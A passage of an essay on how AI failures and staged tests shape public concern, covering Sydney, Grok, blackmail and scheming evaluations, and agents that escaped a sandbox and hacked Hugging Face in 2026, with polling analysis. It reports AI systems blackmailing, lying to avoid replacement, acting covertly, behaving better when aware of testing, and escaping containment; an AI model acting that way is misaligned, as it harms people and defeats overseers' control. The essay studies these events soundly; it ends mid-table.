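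xAI apologised at the end of the week. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, said that "deprecated code", meaning old code that programmers should no longer use, had made Grok too easily influenced by extremist posts on X. The company also said the fault was separate from the language model underneath. But Musk posted on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through Grok's instructions and that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. If so, removing the old code could not have been a complete repair.

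In the same thread Musk joked that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing bias and "mechahitler". The joke and the apology support a resilient reading, in which Grok's behaviour was absurd and the company had dealt with it. The Decoder called xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and traced the failure to Musk's wish to make Grok a political counterweight to other chatbots. This account is more alarming, but it blames Grok's owner, so someone who accepted it could distrust Grok and still trust other chatbots.

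The consequences were modest. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that xAI deleted some of the posts and changed Grok's published instructions, and that Turkey banned the chatbot for insulting its president. X's chief executive resigned the same week, but her departure had reportedly been months in the making. xAI released Grok 4 within days of the posts. On 14 July, the US Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI's agreement shows that officials did not consider the failure serious enough to stop the deal. They must have negotiated it before the failure, though, so it doesn't prove that they found the apology reassuring.

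### What the polls can separate

Sydney's effect on public opinion is hard to measure, mainly because of ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three months before the Bing chatbot, and it had more than 100 million monthly users within two months. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and later that month a widely reported open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A poll can isolate Sydney's effect only if it asked the same question shortly before and shortly after mid-February 2023.

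No published poll seems to have measured how the public reacted to chatbots that failed and were quickly withdrawn or fixed. The closest evidence is a pair of Morning Consult surveys. *Mistrust and Misunderstanding*, published on 9 March 2023, found that half of American adults had heard at least something about AI chatbots. About two thirds were interested in using them for search, though trust was low. Later that spring, *Companies Developing Artificial Intelligence Are Scoring Early Wins With Consumers* reported that awareness had risen from 50 to 57 percent in a month, as had trust in what the systems produced. The rise in trust suggests that Sydney did not badly frighten the public, but the first survey may have come just after the episode, in which case trust could have been recovering from a drop.

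MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) found that the share of American adults who thought AI was safe and secure fell from 48 percent in November 2022 to 39 percent in July 2023. Sydney was only one of many events in those eight months.

A rough calculation suggests that Sydney, Bing's chatbot, probably wasn't the main cause of the nine-point fall in the share of adults who thought AI safe. In March 2023, Morning Consult surveyed 597 managers and technical staff who make or influence technology decisions. NetChoice (2023), which sponsored the survey, reports that 23 percent had heard of the chatbot giving false information. If the same share of all adults had heard of its failures, and they were as likely as anyone else to have thought AI safe beforehand, then only about 11 percent of adults had both heard of the failures and previously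 thought AI safe. Four in five of them would have had to change their minds to produce the fall. More people may have heard about the chatbot's threats than about its false information, but Sydney would still have needed an implausibly strong effect.

Fear of catastrophe did not grow between April and November 2023. In April, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. In November, the figures were 18 and 25 percent. These polls can't show whether concern had jumped in February, because YouGov did not ask the question before then.

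There is even less evidence for Grok. The Next Web (2026) describes Pew Research Center surveys from 2024 to February 2026, in which 71 percent of Americans agreed that AI would make their personal data less secure. The surveys span the failure, but they don't separate its effect from that of other events in those two years.

### Threats from a system too weak to carry them out

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American essayist, used Sydney to argue that failures of this kind will not frighten people into caution. Gwern begins *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* by noting that when someone describes how an AI system might deceive or manipulate its users, people often reply that they will care when a real system tries it and fails to do any harm.

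Gwern argues that such a failure will look incompetent or even endearing, because a competent attempt would have done harm. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened to kill people or report them to the police. Users knew it could do neither, so they shared its messages as jokes and set them to music. Microsoft patched the behaviour as if it were a minor bug, and people got used to it. Gwern compares this to a small child coldly threatening to kill an adult, which is funny because almost all children grow up to be decent people. Parents with good reason to doubt that about their own child might find the same threat chilling.

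Gwern also calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who agree to worry only after a warning shot still decide for themselves what counts as one, so they can dismiss each actual failure as too trivial.

The model of hazards and defences used earlier supports part of this argument. The defence that kept users safe from Sydney's threats was its inability to act on them. A levee that holds in one storm will probably be about as strong in the next, but AI companies were working to make their chatbots more capable. In the same post that explained Sydney's odd behaviour, Microsoft mentioned that users wanted the chatbot to book flights and send email. It was reasonable to laugh at the threats in February 2023, but not to conclude that a later system's threats would be harmless too.

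It is less clear what the threats revealed about the hazard. If a model was only copying the tone of its users and the fiction in its training data, a more capable one might never try to carry out a threat. Gwern's comparison with the child holds only if the words show something about how a stronger system would behave, which a sceptic would deny. Still, Microsoft produced a threatening persona without meaning to, which is evidence of misalignment.

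The argument that every harmless failure is amateurish goes too far, because a system can fail for reasons other than weakness. The bomb at Goldsboro could have exploded, and the accident at Three Mile Island frightened people although it hurt nobody at the time. A capable AI system stopped by luck or skill might look much more like those cases, so the agent breaches of 2026 are a better test of the argument than Sydney.

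The #FreeSydney posts provide some evidence for Gwern's account of the reaction, and the petition's description of a childlike chatbot fits the comparison well. But these sources can't show how many people laughed, or why. Some missed a companion they had enjoyed talking to, which is different from finding its weakness funny. A researcher could test the argument by showing all participants the same threatening messages and telling half of them that the chatbot could send email and spend money. If the threats are funny because the chatbot is weak, that half should be less amused and more worried.

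### Did Sydney bring AI risk to a wider public?

The opposing view is that Sydney introduced many people to the idea that a company might not be able to control its own AI system. Roose, a newspaper columnist rather than an AI safety specialist, wrote for general readers, and his column spread widely. Someone could laugh at the screenshots and still remember months later that Microsoft had not expected what they showed.

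Studies of news coverage are compatible with this view. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 English-language articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Coverage of AI rose tenfold, and articles associated AI more closely with danger. The Sydney episode came in the third month after the release, so it may have contributed. But the articles also focused more on experts and political leaders, which suggests that statements by prominent people drove at least some of the change.

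Social media posts suggest less alarm. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (Koonchanok, Pan and Jang, 2023) found that tweets from December 2022 to June 2023 were mostly neutral to positive, and that negative ones became less common. This is weak evidence about Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, because people could fear it and still like ChatGPT. The tweets also came from people interested enough in ChatGPT to write about it.

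*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers a longer period on the largest Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about the collapse of society or threats to human existence fell from 1.9 percent of the total in the early period to 1.3 percent by April 2025, and predictions about what AI would do in future fell from 5.6 to 1.7 percent. But posts about privacy rose from 0.8 to 2.6 percent, so worry did not simply fade as people got used to chatbots.

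## Do laboratory demonstrations of AI misbehaviour alarm or reassure?

Tay, Sydney and Grok misbehaved in public, whereas in laboratory demonstrations researchers make AI systems misbehave on purpose. These tests can alarm people by showing what a system might do if it had the chance, or reassure them because the testers found the problem first. Many people who worry about AI expected alarm, and thought that clear evidence of misbehaviour, from a test or a small accident, would push governments to act.

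### Hopes for a warning shot

Some people hope that a small AI disaster might lead governments to prevent a large one, because governments have often tightened safety rules for other technologies only after people died. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that much more significant action may eventually make sense, but that this will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. A warning shot could provide that evidence.

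Other people value failures because engineers can learn from them. Investigators learn from a plane crash by examining what broke, and AI researchers may likewise need real examples of misbehaviour to study. A laboratory demonstration could provide those examples without an accident, even if the public never heard about it.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to hoping for a warning shot, partly because they think it callous to wish for a disaster. They also argue that people won't necessarily understand what caused a disaster. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment causes thousands of deaths in many hospitals. The first reports might come from one hospital at a time and blame a power cut, a faulty update or sabotage. By the time investigators identified the AI system, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The campaigners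 conclude that a disaster will serve as a warning only if people already understand the danger. The research on failed terrorist attacks gives this some support, since participants found it hard to judge how close an attack had come to succeeding when they had nothing to compare it with.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, are more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any failure that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a weaker system, and companies could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers could blame the terrorist and say the world needed better AI to defend itself. On a smaller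 scale, much of the press blamed users for Tay's behaviour.

Two points weaken the claim that no warning can come, though neither shows that one will. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a system might be able to start something dangerous but not finish it. Developers also replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own might act early rather than wait and be replaced.

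Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a clear warning would be enough. For years before COVID-19, some experts had worried that a dangerous virus could escape from a laboratory, and researchers still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus did. Yet according to If Anyone Builds It, in August 2025 scientists around the world could still do experiments that make viruses more dangerous, with few restrictions. By contrast, soon after Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up the precursor programme that a report had already recommended. This fits the campaigners' view that a shock helps most when somebody has already worked out what to do.

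A more hopeful argument is that politicians do not need a disaster to take AI risk seriously. Unlike most industrial accidents, an AI catastrophe would threaten them along with everyone else, so they have a personal reason to worry about it once they understand the risk. Supporters of this view compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one. But those governments responded by building the weapons, and their proposals for disarmament came after Hiroshima and failed.

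### What the tests found

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a series of tests in which 16 models from several developers worked as assistants in fictional companies. In the best-known test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 percent of runs, and models from three other companies did so in about 80 percent. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

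In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13 percent of tests, for example by hiding information that mattered to the task. After training designed to stop this behaviour, the figure fell to 0.4 percent.

Earlier tests had produced similar surprises. If Anyone Builds It lists a Claude model that pretended to share its developers' aims, an OpenAI model that hacked its way to winning a computer security challenge, and another that lied and tried to overwrite the model due to replace it.

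Several outlets, including the BBC, used the word "blackmail" in headlines about the results. Critics objected that researchers had written the whole scenario and that a model might only have been playing a part in a story. Anthropic's test of a version that prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real counts against that objection. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded in its written reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. If it had only been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have attempted blackmail more often when it concluded that it was in a test. The finding isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what produced its behaviour.

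Developers presented the results as problems they had caught in testing. OpenAI reported the 13 percent together with the fall to 0.4 percent, so readers learned of the danger and the remedy at the same time. The company had reasons to prefer this resilient reading, but it also chose to publish a failure that nobody outside would otherwise have known about.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law treats such deception as a real hazard, but it doesn't count a demonstration as an incident if the behaviour appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

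Yudkowsky and Soares call humanity's overall response a "collective shrug". They recall that around 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI system lied to its creators or tried to escape. But Yudkowsky and Soares cite no polls, and a muted public response could mean that people found the tests reassuring or that they never heard of them.

### Why one test supports both readings

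A laboratory demonstration gives little information about the hazard or the defences, the two parts of the model used earlier. Researchers create the hazard themselves, so the result can't show how often it arises in ordinary use, just as a crash test can't show how often drivers crash.

How often a situation arises in real use can matter more than how often a model misbehaves in it, but the headline figure gives only the second. Suppose a model attempts blackmail 96 percent of the time in a particular situation, and people use the model 100 million times a day. If that situation arises in one use in a million, the model will attempt blackmail about 96 times a day. If it arises in one use in a billion, the model will do so about once every ten days. Two people can therefore accept the same test result and still differ a thousandfold in their estimates of the danger, because they disagree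 about how common the situation is.

People's reactions also depend on what they believed beforehand. Someone who assumed that AI systems never deceive their developers should find 13 percent alarming, and a later drop to 0.4 percent would not restore their original view, because they now know that the behaviour is possible. Someone who assumed that deception was common and impossible to train away should find the same figures reassuring.

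The fall in the score should reassure people only as far as the training also improved the models' behaviour outside tests. OpenAI and Apollo found that after the training the models' written reasoning referred more often to being tested, and that this accounted for some of the improvement. If the models behave worse when they don't recognise a test, the score may have fallen further than the real risk.

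Yudkowsky and Soares broaden this criticism by comparing AI developers with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and could redesign the spacecraft because they understood its parts. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI developers instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Microsoft's fix for Sydney was of this kind. On this view, a report that developers have fixed a problem is weaker evidence of safety than it would be in an industry that can explain its failures.

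The criticism is fair about much current practice, but it doesn't make the fix worthless. Doctors used some drugs successfully for decades before anyone knew how they worked. However, when nobody understands why a fix works, its success in one setting gives less reason to expect success in another. That is a serious limitation when the next model will be more capable.

Repetition may also dull the response. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a slightly more determined escape attempt by an AI system tomorrow will not be news, and that a more competent one later will seem like an old story. NASA got used to foam strikes in a similar way. But in the research on failed terrorist attacks, further attempts revived people's fear. The difference may be that a failed attack in a city could have killed someone, whereas the AI demonstrations took place in laboratories where nothing was at stake.

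### People who read the warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an experiment on showing people AI misbehaviour, though its main purpose was to test whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, such as how models "think". The researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science through a website for paid research, and questioned them before and after they read several articles. Of the 815 people in the analysis, 718 read neutral explanations of AI. The other 97 read three texts that warned of its dangers, so that the researchers could check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all.

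These three texts were apparently Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests, an academic overview of catastrophic risks, and a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google and warned about the technology.

Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. After reading the warnings, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change over no change. They were also less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Bayes factors this large are strong evidence that answers changed, but they do not measure the size of the changes.

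Confidence in testing fell even though developers present these demonstrations as proof that testing works. Readers may have concluded that if tests keep finding such things, testing cannot be keeping the technology safe. But the researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may have drawn more doubtful answers. Comparison with the 718 people who read neutral texts and answered the same questions could have tested this, but the analysis compared those who had read the warnings only with their own earlier answers. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable, because it rests on a single question that the researchers seem to have asked in the same form both times.

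The result was inconclusive for readers' views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the blackmail tests. Their views on who is to blame when AI does harm, and on whether it will replace human workers, changed little or not at all. The warnings may therefore have produced a general dislike of AI rather than a specific fear of misaligned systems.

A common complaint about the demonstrations is that words such as "blackmail" and "scheming" make them sound worse than they are. In the main experiment, describing AI in human terms made little difference to readers' opinions, and for most of the questions the evidence favoured no effect. That is some reassurance, but the researchers changed the wording only in neutral explanations, not in accounts of misbehaviour.

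The study did not measure the near-miss effect. The three texts mixed a test result with expert opinion and arguments about catastrophe, nobody read a version in which the danger had passed, and participants answered the second set of questions straight after reading. It is still some evidence that people who read such material closely are not indifferent to it. But participants received $16.50 each and had to pass a comprehension test, so people who glimpse a headline on a phone may well be less affected.

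### What would change a sceptic's mind

People who already hold firm views about AI may respond differently. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to read, argue and forecast for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

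The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also estimated how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if each event did happen. The table gives the median answers for some events that resemble demonstrations or warning shots.

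| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: chance of catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: chance of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing subgoals that would serve almost any aim, such as acquiring resources | 14% | 0.15% | 65% | 21% |
| A leading model proves able to deceive human experts for a sustained period | 5% | 0.22% | 15% | 18% |
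| Independent testers conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (longer forecast) | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger (quick forecast) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger (longer forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

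For each event in the table, the median estimate if the event did not happen was 0.10 percent among the sceptics and between 21 and 23 percent in the concerned group.

People who doubt the value of warning shots have cited the rise from 0.10 to 0.25 percent as evidence that even a disaster would hardly move a sceptic. That rise was for the single disaster, though some people in online discussions have attributed it to the pair of escalating disasters. For the pair, the median was 0.32 percent when participants spent no more than ten minutes on the question and 1.3 percent when they spent about an hour. Answers to the question about independent testers were also higher in the longer version, at 1.0 percent compared with 0.25 percent in the quick one. The question about the single disaster had only a quick version, so more thought might have raised that 0.25 percent too.

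A sceptic's earlier estimates also limit how far they can consistently raise their estimate after a disaster. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.10 percent, and the chance of a single AI disaster at 3 percent, can't consistently put the chance of catastrophe after that disaster above about 3.3 percent, because the overall chance would then be higher than 0.10 percent. The median answer was far below that limit, so the sceptics could have raised their estimates much further, but they thought 10,000 deaths would be only weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

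The sceptics' reasons help to explain this. Many thought it would be very difficult to kill everyone, and that society would react if AI started to do serious harm. An event that killed 10,000 people would be evidence that AI was dangerous, but not that it could kill eight billion. One sceptic compared the other side's scenarios to Y2K.

People who raise their estimate of the chance of extinction only slightly may still care about the risk. One participant in the sceptical group thought a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity justified the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both were much too high. Such a person could demand strict regulation after an AI disaster without changing their forecast much. The study measured how likely participants thought one extreme outcome was, but people who hope for a warning shot want it to prompt action.

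In the forecasts, four peer-reviewed demonstrations would have raised the sceptics' median only from 0.10 to 0.15 percent and left the concerned group's at 21 percent. Participants gave opposite reasons for changing so little. A member of the concerned group wrote that such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate", so another example would add little. A sceptic thought the demonstrations would make people unwilling to trust AI to act on its own. That is a resilient reading made in advance, and it has held up poorly, since companies have since given AI agents a great deal of freedom to act.

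A finding that harmed no one could affect the sceptics' forecasts as much as a disaster. In the quick forecasts, their median was 0.25 percent both if independent testers found that models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and if AI killed 10,000 people. They seem to have judged each event by whether it revealed a capability they had doubted. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the question about independent testers would narrow the disagreement between the two groups more than almost any other, but only by about 5 percent.

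### Forecasts of one's own reaction

These figures are predictions that 22 people made in 2023 about what they would think later, not observed changes of mind. There is some evidence that such predictions are unreliable. The concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, one of them from 60 to 30 percent, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

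Those three were reassured by other people's alarm. In the model, public worry strengthens the defences because worried people are more likely to demand precautions. This may also be why, when participants took an hour over the question, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was lower with two escalating disasters than without them. In the quick forecasts it had been higher. Some may have expected the world to respond to such disasters by restricting AI. The participants differed too widely for the median to mean much, as one put the chance of catastrophe after the two disasters at 90 percent and another put it at 6 percent.

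People may also rely on others they trust to interpret a demonstration. Among the events that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would become more worried, and the most informative for the concerned group was whether leading AI safety researchers would become less worried. A change in those researchers' views would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate at all. Dillon left open which interpretation of a near miss prevails in a group whose members disagree, but with AI each side may wait for its own experts, and the same test could alarm one side and leave the other unmoved.

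No published experiment seems to have tested the near-miss effect on AI. An experiment could tell one group of participants nothing, a second about a laboratory demonstration, a third about the demonstration and its repair, and a fourth about a real failure that only luck had kept from doing harm. Researchers could then ask participants how dangerous AI seems and have them choose how much access to give an AI assistant to their own email and bank account, so that being cautious would mean getting less help. If the effects were as large as the fall in perceived risk in the Milan flood study, about 110 people in each group would be enough, or about 440 in all, little more than half the number that Hou and colleagues analysed.

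## Did concern about AI rise after the agent breaches of 2026?

The staged tests of 2025 put nobody outside the laboratory at risk, but in July 2026 a test at OpenAI led to a breach at another company. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack into computers. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for researchers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the agents were looking for information that would help them pass the test.

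### The breaches and the companies' responses

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose system it was (Cluley, 2026, *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*). On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that two of its models were responsible (NPR, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). By then Hugging Face had detected the intruders and stopped them. Horatau (2026), a security engineer who analysed OpenAI's technical report, writes in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and took four private collections of files.

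Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's Claude models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. In September it paused training of its most capable models after another agent slipped past its restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

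The Hugging Face breach was contained, though luck may have helped. It was arguably also a near miss for the wider public. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky its agents had struck another AI company and not ordinary people. Hugging Face's staff knew AI systems well and used one, a Chinese model called GLM 5.2, to detect and respond to the attack. A hospital or a small business might have taken much longer to notice.

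### The alert of 27 June

Critics accuse OpenAI of ignoring warnings. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep blames the people who decided it was safe to keep going "after the warning signs started flashing" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

OpenAI's own report, as Horatau summarises it, supports a milder version of this charge. Since May the agents had been leaving one another messages in a shared software store. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff correctly traced it to the hacking test. The on-call engineer advised that there was no need to stop. OpenAI investigated thoroughly only after the agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. It closed the gaps it found and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later the agents had another way to exchange messages and get out, and by 10 July they were attacking Hugging Face.

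So staff noticed the alert, understood roughly what the agents were doing, and judged it acceptable, perhaps because the test required hacking. No outsider had yet suffered any harm. The FAA's reviewers had judged close encounters over the Potomac in much the same way. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for security did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

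### A warning shot or a badly designed test

On 26 August OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" to itself and the world. Hugging Face had already called it "a wake-up call", according to a headline that Cluley quotes. Companies rarely treat their own failures as signs of vulnerability. Microsoft, for example, had played down Sydney's threats. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom also saw the breach as a sign of vulnerability, calling it the clearest warning shot so far that AI was approaching dangerous levels of ability.

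Much of the early press coverage was alarmed. Newport's sceptical essay *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* notes that the Wall Street Journal called the breach "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and that the Associated Press recalled the *Terminator* films. A second wave of alarm came in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, published its own investigation. Muncaster reports that METR found 1,206 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 had joined the attack.

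The opposing view is that people designed a bad test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued this in an analysis on 11 September, summarised by Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. By that account, OpenAI had switched off some safety restrictions to see how well its models could hack, and its engineers saw a model exploiting a weakness and let the test continue. The 1,200 agents were a single model that OpenAI had run 1,200 times.

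Horatau likewise calls the breach an operational failure. OpenAI had put each agent in a separate container but let them all reach one shared program that had access to the internet. He writes that security engineers have known for decades to assume that a sandbox will eventually fail, and that OpenAI did not plan for this. Two other experts criticised the test in Scientific American. Casper said it appeared neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Saxe thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off completely, though he acknowledged not knowing the details.

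The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that reporters and politicians accepted a story in which the AI industry was advertising the power of its own products. He objects especially to commentators who wrote that the agents had formed "civilizations". He also points out that METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the breach had gone. This criticism is fair, and it means METR's report isn't enough to determine how much OpenAI is to blame.

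Higgins is less convincing when he says that the agents were not really hacking because OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. According to Horatau, who is skeptical of the "rogue AI" story, the agents found an unknown flaw in the software store and used a forged pass to gain an administrator's powers. That is hacking even if the restrictions were weak.

Human error and misalignment can also occur together. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Hugging Face Incident* allows that OpenAI may have botched the test and that the agents were in some sense doing as they were told. It presumes that nobody told them not to hack another company for the answers, but still counts this as a misaligned AI going rogue. That fits the definition of misalignment given earlier, whether or not OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

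Some people dismissed the breach, much as others had dismissed Y2K. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes one who called it a marketing pitch for OpenAI's models. The article calls this ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models, took several days to notice and had law enforcement get involved. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, an expert named Hulme says that AI companies have an incentive to show that their models are powerful, but accepts that the agents acted with considerable autonomy and that OpenAI's security failed. The later pauses and the shelved release make a marketing stunt even less likely, since both cost OpenAI money.

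### How blaming people can reassure or alarm

Townhall found the Bulletin's analysis reassuring about AI itself, concluding that AI is still a tool whose behaviour depends on the people who set it up. It criticised Congress for using the breach to argue for more government power. If one careless team caused the breach, the remedy is to hold that team responsible, and there is little reason to fear the technology.

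Others accepted that people were to blame but were no less worried. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published on Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio rejects the idea of a rogue AI but worries about the people who build such systems and then hide behind the results. Hobbhahn also puts the responsibility on OpenAI: "You have to be able to contain it." He asked CBS News what to expect from much more powerful models if the company could not contain this one.

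A human error has more signal value if people elsewhere are likely to make it too, as at Three Mile Island. Horatau thinks most medium-sized organisations would recognise the same weaknesses in their own systems, which makes the error ordinary and therefore more worrying.

Someone might have thought that one leading AI laboratory in ten had security weak enough for its agents to break out, with only as much confidence as one failure in ten trials would justify. By a rough calculation, the OpenAI breach should raise that estimate from 10 to 18 percent, and the Anthropic disclosure should then raise it to 25 percent. These figures are somewhat too high because they leave out laboratories whose tests went smoothly and so had nothing to announce.

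The repeated failures at OpenAI are also evidence against the comforting view that the problem was a single human oversight. The repairs in early July should have fixed a single oversight, but the agents got out again within days. On 19 July, according to Horatau, a different model found material left over from the first intrusion and used it to take control of more of OpenAI's systems. A company with strong reasons to contain such agents had tried and failed more than once, though this doesn't show that nobody can contain them.

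Astral Codex Ten remarks that AI systems had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as top human experts, so people who followed the field had already taken both facts into account. The breaches mainly showed them that one company's defences were poor. Most of the public knew much less about the hazard, so they had more reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

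### Before and after July

Pollsters would have needed to ask the same question shortly before and soon after 16 July to find out whether the public became more worried. The published results only partly meet that condition.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September found a widely reported rise in concern. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure since the pollsters first asked the question in March. Only 11 percent thought the impact was positive.

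The comparison with August can show little about the effect of the Hugging Face breach, because people had already heard about it by then. The rise is also small enough to be chance. If the August poll was the same size and opinion had not changed, the two polls would still differ by at least three points about 12 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real three-point change, the pollsters would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll. The record high is weak evidence too. If the pollsters had asked every month from March and opinion had stayed the same, the latest of the seven results would have been the highest about one time in seven.

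Quinnipiac University in Connecticut asked the same question before and after the breaches. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll from March, found that 55 percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure was 53 percent in Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. If the two polls were about the same size, the real change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of three. So the breaches don't seem to have made many more people expect AI to harm them personally. But people can be alarmed by the hacking of a company in New York without expecting any difference in their daily lives.

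Polls on the pace of AI development are harder to compare because pollsters worded their questions differently. In February, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and found 71 percent among Democrats, 66 among Republicans and 59 among Independents, or about 65 percent overall if the groups were similar in size. In October, after the breaches, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64 percent, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

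| Question | Before the breaches | After the breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | Below 39% in every poll since March | 36% in August; 39% in the four days to 20 September (1,277 adults) |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025; 55% on 19–23 March 2026 (1,397 adults) | 53% in a poll of adults released on 30 September |
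| Is AI advancing or developing too fast? (various pollsters) | 63% on 17–23 February (Pew); 71% on 9–11 May (YouGov) | 64% in a poll published on 8 October (AP-NORC) |

None of the three rows shows a clear jump. The polls could have missed a rise of a few points, but not one of ten or more, at least on these questions.

### Fears that match the breaches

General questions about harm may also miss a rise in concern, because a breach by AI agents should mainly affect how people feel about AI systems that hack or act on their own. Several polls in September and October asked about this.

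CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share were worried that people would use the models to harm others. Blaze News (2026) reports a Politico poll on how great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which people rated a list of possible dangers.

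| Poll and dates (2026) | Sample | What people answered |
|---|---|---|
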